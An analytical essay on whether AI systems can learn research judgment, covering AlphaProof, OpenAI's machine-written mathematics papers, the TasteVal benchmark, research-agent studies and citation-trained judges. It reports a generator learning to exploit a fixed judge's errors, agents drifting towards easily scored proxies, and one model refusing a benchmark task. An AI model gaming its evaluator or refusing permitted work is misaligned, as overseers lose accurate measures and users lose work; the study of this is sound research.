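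Silver and Sutton's examples have the same difficulty. Their best evidence is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started from about 100,000 formal proofs by people, generated 100 million more, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It learned by working with a program that checks every step of a proof, so it had exact rules, trials that were easy to run, and a certain result. For new materials, they propose measurements from a simulator. For global warming, they suggest a reward based on the level of carbon dioxide in the air. That level is a real signal from the world, but there is only one atmosphere, it responds over decades, and nobody could tell how much of a change was due to the system's advice.

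Silver and Sutton are right that a perfect simulator is unnecessary, since people have never had one and still learn from experiments. But their essay doesn't provide a way to get a frequent and trustworthy signal about whether a line of research was worth pursuing. Strength and accuracy are good rewards once somebody has decided to look for a stronger material or a more accurate model. Silver and Sutton also accept that real-world trials, such as those of a new drug, take time, and they count the delay as a possible safety benefit because it may slow AI self-improvement.

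Silver and Sutton's approach offers less to alignment research. They suggest that a badly chosen reward could be corrected step by step as people notice its bad effects, although they say that this guarantees nothing. It would work only for effects that people notice early enough to reverse.

### How people learn from so few trials

Human researchers are the best evidence that learning judgment doesn't require millions of trials. A scientist may have a reputation for good taste after a few dozen projects. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that chess masters need about 10,000 hours of practice. At an hour a game, that is about 10,000 games, while AlphaZero played 44 million. Kahneman and Klein also note that a child can learn to tell dogs from cats without seeing thousands of either.

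A researcher gets more practice than the number of projects suggests, because a single project contains hundreds of smaller predictions, such as whether a program will run, whether a measurement will repeat and whether a result will survive a control experiment. Many of these have a clear answer within a day. Researchers also learn from other people's projects when they read papers and argue with colleagues. Similarly, Kahneman and Klein suggest that an experienced fire commander has imagined many more fires than he has fought, through years of thinking and talking about them. A machine could in principle learn from both its own predictions and other people's projects, and it could read far more papers than any person.

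It is less clear how good the resulting judgment is. People usually judge a researcher's taste by the success of her past work and the opinion of her peers, but the NeurIPS experiments show how much peers disagree even about finished papers. Among thousands of researchers, some will succeed repeatedly by luck, and Kahneman and Klein warn that lucky people tend to mistake their luck for skill. Some researchers surely have better judgment than others, but it is hard to tell who they are because there are so few trials, which also makes it hard to train a machine.

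People also learn more from each trial than the self-play loop does. From a lost game, AlphaGo Zero's value network learns only that the positions in it led to a loss, and it needs thousands of other games to separate the bad moves from the good ones. A researcher whose experiment fails can look for the cause. If she finds that a sensor was drifting, she keeps her confidence in the hypothesis and checks the sensor in every later experiment. One such failure can teach her as much as a long series of results with unknown causes, but only if she has identified the cause correctly.

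## Research judgment where results can be scored

Some research results can be scored quickly and with certainty, and formal mathematics is the closest to a game in this respect. Developers can train a machine on these scores, much as DeepMind trained AlphaZero, or use them to measure how good a machine's research decisions already are.

### A proof checker as referee

Mathematicians can write a statement and its proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The statement is like a starting position, each step of the proof is like a move, and the player wins when nothing is left to prove. As in Go, the rules are exact, the player can start over any number of times, and a computer can determine with certainty whether the player has won. But there is no opponent and no fixed set of moves, since a step may introduce almost any formula.

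DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in July 2024, learns in a loop much like AlphaZero's:

1. A language model translates a large number of ordinary mathematics problems into Lean.
2. A neural network suggests steps for each problem, and a tree search explores where they lead, looking for either a proof or a disproof.
3. Lean checks the result.
4. Training makes the network more likely to suggest steps that worked, which brings harder problems within reach.

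Because the program also looks for disproofs, a badly translated problem is still useful practice. If the translation turned a true statement into a false one, the network still learns from disproving it.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the one that the fewest contestants solved. A separate DeepMind program solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the contest problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, while the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. When a problem was too hard, the program generated variations on it, proved what it could and trained on those proofs before trying the original again. The variations gave it practice at about the right level of difficulty, as an equally strong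 opponent does in self-play.

AlphaProof is good evidence that AlphaZero's loop works outside board games, in a subject where nobody can list the possible moves. It learned which steps are worth trying, which is part of a mathematician's judgment, but not which problems are worth solving, because its problems all came from people or were variations on theirs.

### The state of machine-found proofs in late 2026

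General-purpose models now find new proofs as well. OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* describes a result on the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs in a flat arrangement of points can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had long believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible. The model found better ones, although nobody had trained it specifically for mathematics or set it up to search through proof strategies. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it.

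OpenAI's later releases have been too large for that kind of attention. On 6 October 2026 it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known open problem in theoretical computer science.

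The results have been only partly checked. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company also revised 14 others, correcting proofs, statements and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the errors, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit found them.

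Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some of the proofs without a Lean version will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. That would help in assessing the model's judgment as well as its reliability, because a list of successes does not show what kinds of problem it fails to solve.

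On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. One concerns how waves concentrate and implies the Kakeya conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, in any number of dimensions. Another is a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which limits how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems and which computer scientists had long assumed to be true. OpenAI published both proofs. Inc. Russia reports that three specialists are coordinating the review of the second, two of whom helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999. OpenAI is withholding the third proof, which runs to 1,147 pages and concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics, while a committee of five physicists examines it.

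If reviewers confirm the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a machine will have overturned another belief shared by nearly all specialists, as AlphaGo did in a small way with Move 37. Such a result is easier to accept in mathematics than in most fields, because reviewers who find the conclusion implausible can still follow the steps or have Lean check them.

### What the checker leaves unscored

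Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean. A person still has to check that this is the statement people care about and that the Lean proof matches the paper. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, along with a Lean version. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof does not match the one in the paper, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean version solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

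A correct proof may also be of little use to other mathematicians. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. He said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Lean also does not check who had an idea first. After OpenAI released an earlier set of ten results, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

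The largest omission from the score is whether a theorem was worth proving. Lean accepts a proof that 317 + 452 = 769 just as it accepts a proof of a famous conjecture. A program that chose its own statements and earned a point for each one it proved would do best by proving trivial ones. AlphaProof could not do this because people supplied the problems, and OpenAI's staff decided which of their model's results were significant enough to publish.

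Several mathematicians told Scientific American that they suspected the model had posed some of the questions itself, because those questions were too specific, or too contrary to what experts believed, for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of them. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. Even if the mathematicians are right, the proofs show only that the model could answer its own questions. Whether the questions were good depends on what mathematicians do with the answers.

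### TasteVal's experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn built TasteVal to measure judgment in machine-learning experiments, a more typical kind of research. It supplies the problem and tests how well a person or model designs experiments and interprets the results.

The benchmark has eight tasks, which stay secret so that developers cannot train models on them, but the paper describes one that the team did not use. The researcher must choose 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages. A fixed program then trains a small language model on the selection. The score is how well that model predicts new text, with every language counting equally. An equal share of the selection would be about 55 million tokens per language, but the pool has only 12 million tokens of Zulu, compared with about 1.2 billion of German. The researcher has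 to decide whether to repeat the Zulu text four or five times or give Zulu less space. The researcher also has to decide how much of the advertising, menus and spam to remove.

TasteVal compares people and models on their choice of experiments instead of their programming. The person or model under test describes each experiment in words, and a separate agent, called the Coder, writes the program, runs it and reports the numbers. The Coder is always the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and is not told whether it is working for a person. Other programs reject any description that leaves research decisions to the Coder and any report in which the Coder offers advice.

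Each attempt is limited to 40 hours on one GPU, with one experiment running at a time. After every scored experiment, the researcher sees a score on practice data, but the official result comes from separate test data. Jaffe and Sherburn gave 20 models six attempts at each task. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field first. The best human attempt at each task is the expert baseline.

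The main measure, the compute multiplier, is

GPU-hours the expert needed ÷ GPU-hours the model needed,

where both figures are for reaching the same score. The comparison uses the final score of whichever did worse. Suppose the expert finishes with a score of 1 after 40 hours and the model passes that score after 20. The model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model instead finishes its 40 hours with a score of 0.6, which the expert had passed after 10, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. TasteVal combines attempts by multiplying the figures and taking the appropriate root, so one attempt of each kind would give √(2 × 0.25) ≈ 0.71.

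| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score relative to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| Best expert on each task | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose whole interval lies above the expert's level. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can differ enormously between them. Opus 5.5 also refused one of the tasks. However, the human standard is high because it uses the best of several experts, while the models' figures are averages over their attempts. A human attempt cost $9,123 on average, about thirty times as much as one by Opus 5.5.

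Opus 5.5 reached the expert's level in less than half the time but ended up only 14% better. The leading models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final score relative to the expert has doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period. "Twice the taste" in TasteVal's sense therefore means only that a model reaches a known level twice as fast.

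Part of this taste is calculation, as it was in the game engines. Opus 5.0's multiplier was 0.58 at its lowest reasoning-effort setting, 0.97 at the middle one and 1.29 at the highest. In a further test, the model had to keep working while an experiment ran until it had either produced 200,000 tokens of thought and other output or received the result. Under this rule, it often wrote down numerical predictions in advance and listed the conditions under which it would abandon an experiment. This seems to have helped, but the estimated gain of 1.38 times has an interval from 0.86 to 2.18.

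Predicting an experiment's result without running it is closer to what an engine's value network does. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments from earlier attempts, along with the scores of the experiments that had come before each one. They measured each error relative to the typical change between consecutive scores in the same attempt. Guessing that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.61, and random variation between training runs made errors below about 0.21 impossible. The best models have closed about half of the gap between those two figures. They can therefore screen out some poor experiments in advance, but they still need to run most experiments to be sure of the results.

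### Hiding the score

Researchers in TasteVal learn within minutes how good their finished work is, which rarely happens outside games and contests. In the most informative part of the study, Jaffe and Sherburn took this feedback away on four of the tasks by removing the practice data used for scoring, the scores and the scoring program. The instructions said that a hidden score existed but not how it worked. Two models attempted these versions, again six times each.

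| Model | Multiplier with score (95% interval) | Multiplier without score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 (0.64–1.85) | 0.54 (0.23–1.34) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 (0.06–0.28) | 0.057 (0.021–0.16) |

Both multipliers fell by half or a little more. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The interval for the share of its original multiplier that Opus 5.0 retained is 19% to 104%, so the data are compatible with a large loss or none.

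The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts worked with the score visible. Experts would presumably be less efficient without it too. If hiding the score also halved their efficiency, Opus 5.0 would be about level with them, at 0.54/0.5 ≈ 1.1. If they lost only a tenth, it would be well behind, at 0.54/0.9 = 0.6. The figure of 0.54 is therefore best read as a lower limit on how the model compares with experts under equal conditions. The team didn't test Opus 5.5 with the score hidden, so its lead of 2.3 times applies only to work with a visible score.

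These results still deserve more weight than the headline figure in arguments about research in general, because they come closer to how researchers usually work. They suggest that a good part of the models' apparent taste is skill at responding to a reliable score. To find out whether the same is true of people, Jaffe and Sherburn would need to give experts the hidden version too, preferably on more than four tasks.

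Without a score, both models made their own tests in almost every attempt. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that might resemble the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and performance on that data often predicted the real result poorly. Building a good substitute for the score takes research judgment, and the newer model seems to have been better at it. But both models lost a similar share of their efficiency without the score, so this comparison gives no evidence that newer models depend less on having one.

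Even these versions were easier than much real research. They still had a right answer, and Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the instructions carefully so that success would not depend on a lucky guess about it. A researcher in a new field may have to decide what should count as success before anyone can measure it.

### Weak points that the scores hide

The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human researchers first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random start. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment. People usually changed one thing at a time and more often stopped an experiment that was going badly.

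This observation comes from transcripts, and TasteVal does not score it. Surprisingly, the best models could match or beat the experts despite this weakness. This is probably because the team had designed the tasks so that scores varied little by chance, and in that case mistaking luck for progress does little harm. In a field with noisier measurements, the same habit could lead a researcher in the wrong direction for months.

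The team also examined how original the work was. They had another model, Fable 5.0, search the literature and label 540 of the models' official submissions:

- **Tuned** submissions follow an existing recipe and adjust its settings.
- **Composed** ones combine known components in a new way.
- **Modified** ones change the structure of at least one component.
- **Invented** ones contain a component that does not exist in the literature.

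None of the 540 was labelled invented, and neither were any of about 1,600 experiments from the most successful attempts. No human submission was labelled invented either. Of the experts' submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether the models or the experts are better at inventing methods. The result suggests that competently combining known methods was the best use of 40 GPU-hours for both.

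TasteVal did not test how well models choose problems. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge this, but in their illustrative forecasts of AI progress they assume that this ability improves as fast as the ones they measured. They also note that AI companies may not yet be training models directly for this kind of taste, in which case the improvement since 2023 is a by-product of better models in general. TasteVal is therefore evidence of how good the models' judgment is, but much weaker evidence that they could acquire it through practice.

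### Open questions and withheld answers

In a broader test, AI agents receive a research question but no measure of progress. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, took the questions from three well-received machine-learning papers and withheld the answers. One was whether a network that plays a box-pushing puzzle forms plans internally, much like the question Jenner and colleagues had asked about Leela's chess network. The others were about patterns in the outputs of language models and how networks with memory represent time.

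In their system, Station, six agents based on models from three companies work without internet access, choosing their own directions, running experiments and writing papers for one another. Another agent then combines the results into a report. Du and Chung had divided each original paper's conclusions into 10 to 12 findings, and a model checked which of these the report stated and supported with evidence. An author of the puzzle paper graded six reports without knowing which system had produced them and agreed with the model on 64 of 66 judgments.

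Station recovered 76% of the findings on planning, 70% of those on language models and 42% of those on memory, an average of 62.7%. The other systems tested averaged 14% to 21%. The puzzle paper appeared in 2025, so some agents may have learned its conclusions in training, and turning off the internet would not remove that knowledge. But prior knowledge alone is unlikely to explain the result, because other systems using the same or similar models recovered only 6% to 19% of that paper's findings.

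Much of the difference seems to come from making the agents persist. One agent supervises the others and holds them to a chosen direction for at least 60 of the run's 300 rounds. Every 50 rounds, each agent must review its work as an outside expert would. Without these two rules, recovery on the planning question fell from 76% to 58% over three runs. The loss was greatest for findings that depended on earlier ones, such as whether changing the network's internal plan changed its behaviour to match. Knowing when to continue is part of research taste, and the designers supplied some of that taste through these rules.

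The agents still drifted towards questions that were easy to score. Du and Chung call this the streetlight effect, after the habit of searching where the light is good. On the memory question, the original paper explains how networks represent and forget information. The agents often worked on improving the networks' performance instead, probably because they could track it as a number. This fits the hidden-score results from TasteVal, since both suggest that current systems work best when they get feedback on their progress.

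Scoring agents on whether they recover published findings gives no credit to an agent that finds something better than the original paper. The test of the four grandmasters had the same flaw, since it counted only AlphaZero's move as correct. To assess ideas that this score misses, Du and Chung asked one of the puzzle paper's authors to rate 24 of the agents' research proposals that did not overlap with the paper's findings. The author gave 75% of them a score of 1 or 2 out of 5 and said that they concentrated on minor details that would reveal little about the main question. This is one person's opinion, and an author may well favour the questions that the paper pursued, but it is one of the few direct assessments of what agents choose to investigate.

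Two further questions had no original paper to compare with. One was about subliminal learning, in which one language model picks up a trait from another through unrelated data, such as a liking for cats from lists of numbers. The agents found that the transfer worked best when training could change an intermediate amount of the student model. Human researchers reported the same pattern in a paper released after the agents' training data ended. The agents also found a method, which Du and Chung believe is new, for restoring the transfer where it had failed.

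These findings suggest that agents without a score to guide them can sometimes produce results that interest specialists. But people chose both questions and suggested where to look, each question was run only once, and people then searched the output by hand for findings that seemed interesting.

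## Citations and expert opinion as substitutes for a win

Most research has no proof checker or test score, so developers need a measurable proxy for success to train research taste there. In 2026 several teams tried citations, journal decisions and expert opinions.

### A judge trained on citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to judge papers and another to propose ideas. From 2.1 million papers published up to 2024, they formed 720,341 pairs in which one paper had significantly more citations than the other. They paired papers from the same field and about the same time, because citation habits differ between fields and older papers have had longer to be cited.

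The judge reads the two titles and abstracts, writes out some reasoning and names the paper it expects to have more citations. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The model answers each question several times, and training makes an answer more or less likely in proportion to

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If six of eight answers are right, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. Unlike AlphaZero, the judge produces reasons, but the reward depends only on its final choice, so a good choice gets the same reward whether the argument for it is good or bad.

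In testing, the judge sees each pair of papers twice, once in each order, and gets credit only if it is right both times. Guessing at random each time would score 25%, and always choosing the first paper would score 0%. The table shows the results for a judge with 30 billion parameters.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers of 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
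| Reviewers' scores at ICLR, a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention (Altmetric scores) | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations in physics, after training on computer science only | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| Citations in mathematics, after training on computer science only | 79.9% | 83.3% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% on the first test, although Tong and colleagues had not trained it for the task. The judge got only 11 more of the 1,000 pairs right, a difference that could easily be luck. A much larger general model can apparently predict citations about as well as a small specialised one.

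Some of the improvement may also come from greater consistency. The smallest model scored 5.3% before training, far below chance, probably because its answer depended mostly on which paper came first. It scored 61.9% afterwards, and much of that gain could have come from learning to ignore the order. The larger models were less affected by order before training, so they had less to gain in this way.

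### A tournament of ideas

The second model, the generator, receives the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and proposes a follow-up. Training used 4,000 such papers from the first seven months of 2025 and repeated three steps:

1. The generator writes a group of *G* ideas for the same paper.
2. The judge compares every idea with every other one.
3. Each idea's reward is the number of comparisons it won, divided by *G* − 1. Training makes the ideas with above-average rewards more likely.

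With four ideas there are six comparisons. If the ideas win 3, 2, 1 and 0 of them, the rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. As in self-play, the average is always one half because every comparison has one winner, so four brilliant ideas receive the same total reward as four dull ones.

The referee was a smaller version of the judge, with 4 billion parameters. For the evaluation, three other language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) voted on which of two ideas had more potential. The trained generator's ideas won 81.5% of comparisons with ideas from the same model before training. Against ideas from the three voting models, the generator won 54.2% on average, up from 30.3% before training.

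Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation relies mainly on language models and that nobody has tested the ideas in experiments. One of their comparisons also suggests that the citations were less important than they appear. When the generator was trained with a referee that had never seen citation data, it still won 73.0% of its comparisons with the untrained version. An unchanged generator would win about half, so roughly 23 of the 31.5 percentage points gained with the citation-trained referee came from training on an ordinary language model's judgments, and citation training added the other 8.5.

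### What journals accept

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object to using citations to measure judgment. Citations take years to accumulate, depend partly on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections, and do not yet exist when someone has to decide whether an idea is worth pursuing. Gong and colleagues used journals' decisions instead.

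The researchers sorted the journals in each of eight fields into four tiers. They reduced each article to a short pitch giving its research question and theoretical framing, without methods, results or names. They then trained small language models on 2,094 to 5,593 pitches per field, each labelled with the tier of the journal that published the article. The models had to predict the tier of new pitches, all from articles published after June 2025, where guessing would be right 25% of the time.

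The best models for the eight fields scored from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. Training all the models took only about $80 in fees and 72 GPU-hours, because researchers had already done the work and editors had already judged it, so no one had to carry out millions of new projects.

In management, Gong and colleagues also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members to judge the same 120 pitches.

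| Evaluator, management pitches | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best trained model | 59.2% |
| Expert majority, where there was no tie | 41.6% |
| Majority of 174 junior researchers, where there was no tie | 40.8% |
| Average individual expert | 36.2% |
| Average of 11 leading general models | 31.1% |

The experts hardly agreed with one another on the tiers. Gong and colleagues conclude that taste lies partly in the institution, citing Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge. No single editor can state the standard or apply it reliably, but a machine can learn it from the record of many editors' decisions.

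The team also used reinforcement learning to train a model to reason in writing before choosing a tier. It scored only 40.3%, while every model that learned to give the label directly scored at least 55.0%. This fits the idea that people and machines apply such standards better than they explain them. But the result comes from one training method in one field, and one model's poor written reasoning does not show that good reasons are unavailable.

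The comparison with the experts is somewhat unfair, because the models were trained on thousands of labelled examples from the same journals. They may have learned which subjects and styles each tier publishes rather than how to recognise a good idea. Gong and colleagues reply that untrained models would have done better than chance if surface cues were enough, but an untrained model would not know which cues go with which tier. When the pitches were compressed to short statements, the largest trained model fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but a small one fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, so at least the small model had relied heavily on wording or detail.

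Standards also changed over time. A model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the recent pitches, while the same type of model trained on newer articles scored 58.3%. The model trained on older articles placed about 50% too many pitches in the top tier, which Gong and colleagues attribute to rising competition for space in the best journals.

### Whose taste?

In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume that researchers weigh the same qualities differently, whereas using a single score for research ideas assumes that good researchers would mostly agree. Their system scores each proposal on six criteria, including novelty, generality and depth. It then calculates a preference between proposals from a weighted sum of the differences in their scores, plus some conditional rules.

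Suppose proposal A scores 2 points higher on novelty and proposal B scores 1 point higher on generality. A researcher who weights the two criteria equally prefers A. One who weights generality three times as heavily as novelty prefers B, since 2 × 1 is less than 1 × 3. They disagree even though both accept the same scores and neither has made a mistake.

The system starts with weights for researchers in general and adjusts them to one person. Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each made 15 comparisons for the adjustment and 10 more for testing. The system scored 0.693. A score of 1 would mean it predicted every test choice correctly in both orders, and confident choices counted for more. The best competing method scored 0.642. Starting from Tong and colleagues' judge instead of the system's own general weights lowered the score to 0.644.

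But the general weights alone scored 0.680. With only 70 test comparisons, the gain from personal adjustment is about one more correct prediction. The study is better evidence that researchers' tastes differ than that the system learned them, because two of the seven researchers made opposite choices on the same pairs of proposals. In a separate trial with 20 researchers, the system did rank proposals that people later opened, refined or adopted above those chosen by a simpler method.

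In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) looked for cases in which experts agree. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience to judge them. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched a colleague's only 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

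According to Baig and colleagues, 17% of the disagreements arose because somebody had misread the proposal. Another 23% came from different expectations, for instance about whether a technique would keep working on other models, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, novelty and practicality. Agreement rose to 68% when the team kept only revised scores that the researcher was very confident in.

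The final test also required a gap of at least two points between the proposals, which left 92 pairs. An experienced researcher would agree with the chosen answers an estimated 77% of the time. Baig and colleagues give an alternative estimate of 83%, but it covers only 50 of the pairs. Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, and the other models' scores were statistically indistinguishable from chance.

The test is small, with a margin of about ten points either way on each model's score, but its results differ sharply from those of scored experiments. Claude Opus 5 was near chance here, although it had roughly matched the best human experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal experiments. One cause was that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs with different questions, which implies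 that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18.

The filtering also inflates the human figure, because the 92 pairs are those on which somebody was confident and saw a large difference. A researcher choosing between her two best ideas faces a much closer decision. The ten researchers could also agree and still be wrong, since they may all share a mistaken expectation about future AI systems.

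### A referee that can be fooled

Tong and colleagues' tournament resembles self-play because the generator competes against its own outputs and improves by winning. But a model trained on past citations picks the winner, so an idea can win because the model overrates it. In Go, the rules determine who has won, however persuasive a losing position looks.

Even an honest mistake by the judge makes the winners look better than they are. Suppose the judge's score for an idea is its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed around zero. Among ideas with a given score, the average quality is

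score × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error).

If the two variances are equal, ideas that score 2 have an average quality of 1, and the rest of their score is error. Choosing high scorers still helps, but only half as much as it appears to.

Training can give worse results than choosing, because the generator can learn to write the kind of idea that the judge scores wrongly. If this raised the variance of the error to four times that of quality, the same score of 2 would correspond to a quality of only 0.4. Wang and colleagues' adversary beat KataGo by learning to exploit its mistakes. Like KataGo in that attack, the judge stays fixed while the generator trains, and its own training included none of the generator's ideas. The smaller judge that served as referee scored 77.3% on citations of papers up to 2024, but that doesn't measure its accuracy on ideas designed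 to get high scores from it.

Generated abstracts are an obvious way to fool a judge trained on published ones. When a published abstract claims that a method works, somebody has usually built and tested the method. A generated abstract can make the same claim about a method nobody has tried, and the judge's training data contains few examples that would teach it to doubt the claim.

*IdeaTaste* (2026), a benchmark of more than 90,000 AI-written proposals in four areas of computer science, provides some indirect evidence. In blind reviews, experts found that the AI proposals fell short of human papers least in presentation and most in expected success. Tong and colleagues' generator did not write these proposals, so this is not a case of a model exploiting its judge. But it shows that models are already better at presenting proposals than at coming up with them, and a judge that reads only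 abstracts could widen that gap.

Three different models preferred the trained generator's ideas, so it had not merely found a quirk of one judge. But all language models learn from similar text and may favor the same things. A better test would have human experts rate ideas from successive stages of training without knowing which came first. If the judge's ratings kept rising while the experts' ratings levelled off or fell, the generator would be exploiting the judge.

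### Could such a signal favour a Move 37?

AlphaGo chose move 37 despite its tiny prior probability because the search also used estimates of who would win, which ultimately came from game results. The tournament of ideas has no second source of information to override the judge's opinion. An idea that the judge dismisses loses every comparison and gets a score of 0, when the average is one half, so training makes the generator less likely to propose similar ideas.

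This objection is strongest for ideas that experts would reject on sight. Other original ideas are merely hard to think of, and experts recognise their value as soon as they hear them. A judge that had learned the experts' standards could reward these ideas, and a generator that tried thousands of possibilities might find some that people had missed.

Citations also reflect more than first impressions. A paper that reviewers disliked can still collect citations once other researchers have tried its method and found that it works, and in Tong and colleagues' data that paper counts as the winner. The delay in citations, which Gong and colleagues see as a flaw, gives researchers time to change their minds. A journal's decision records only what a few people thought before that happened. Citations are therefore probably a better signal than journal decisions for finding a research equivalent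 of Move 37.

Citations and expert opinion are still poor substitutes for a win. An idea that nobody has tried has no citations, so the judge has to rate it by how similar ideas have done. Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as the citations it can expect over its whole future, but they have to train on those it has received so far, which they accept may miss work whose importance emerges late. *TastyBench*, an earlier attempt to measure research taste by how quickly papers gather citations, also suspects that its measure was flawed. Gong and colleagues warn that models trained on journal decisions may inherit the journals' preference for incremental work.

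Tong and colleagues reply that the judge's skill transfers. It improved on papers from a later year, on reviewers' scores and online attention, and in fields it had not trained on. It also improved on pairs of papers linked to the same computer scientist, so it was not just recognizing famous authors or institutions. These tests make it unlikely that the judge learned only accidental features of its training data.

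Transfer between fields was incomplete. In physics, training on computer science alone produced a gain of 6.5 percentage points, compared with 16.8 from training on every field. In mathematics, the gains were 3.4 and 9.8 points. More importantly, later citations, reviewers' scores and online attention all measure what people think of a paper. A judge that transfers between these measures has learned something stable about scientific opinion, but a mistake shared by the whole community would transfer just as well.

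Experts gave the worst ratings to proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper, and *IdeaTaste* concludes that these were weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. That is very likely true of most of them, just as most moves that no professional would consider are bad. But expert ratings cannot identify the exceptions. A panel of professionals shown Move 37 in 2015 would probably have rated it among the worst moves too. AlphaGo's developers could find out that the move was good because they had game results, which are a better test than a panel's opinion.

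### When the original authors judge the work

Experts can give a more reliable opinion if they have already spent months on the same question. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data receives unfamiliar data. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use to write a paper on each question. The researchers who wrote the submissions then reviewed the agent's papers.

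Reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas. Their judgment failed later, when they tested the hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked data, abandoned the most ambitious ones within ten hours and never started again. The agent working on unfamiliar data discarded six approaches in the first 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no such method could work. Its reviewer called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unused.

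A repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had similar problems, although that agent spent its whole budget in just over two days. Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have favoured their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team were already known to doubt that AI would soon improve itself without limit, and they have published the reviews so others can check them.

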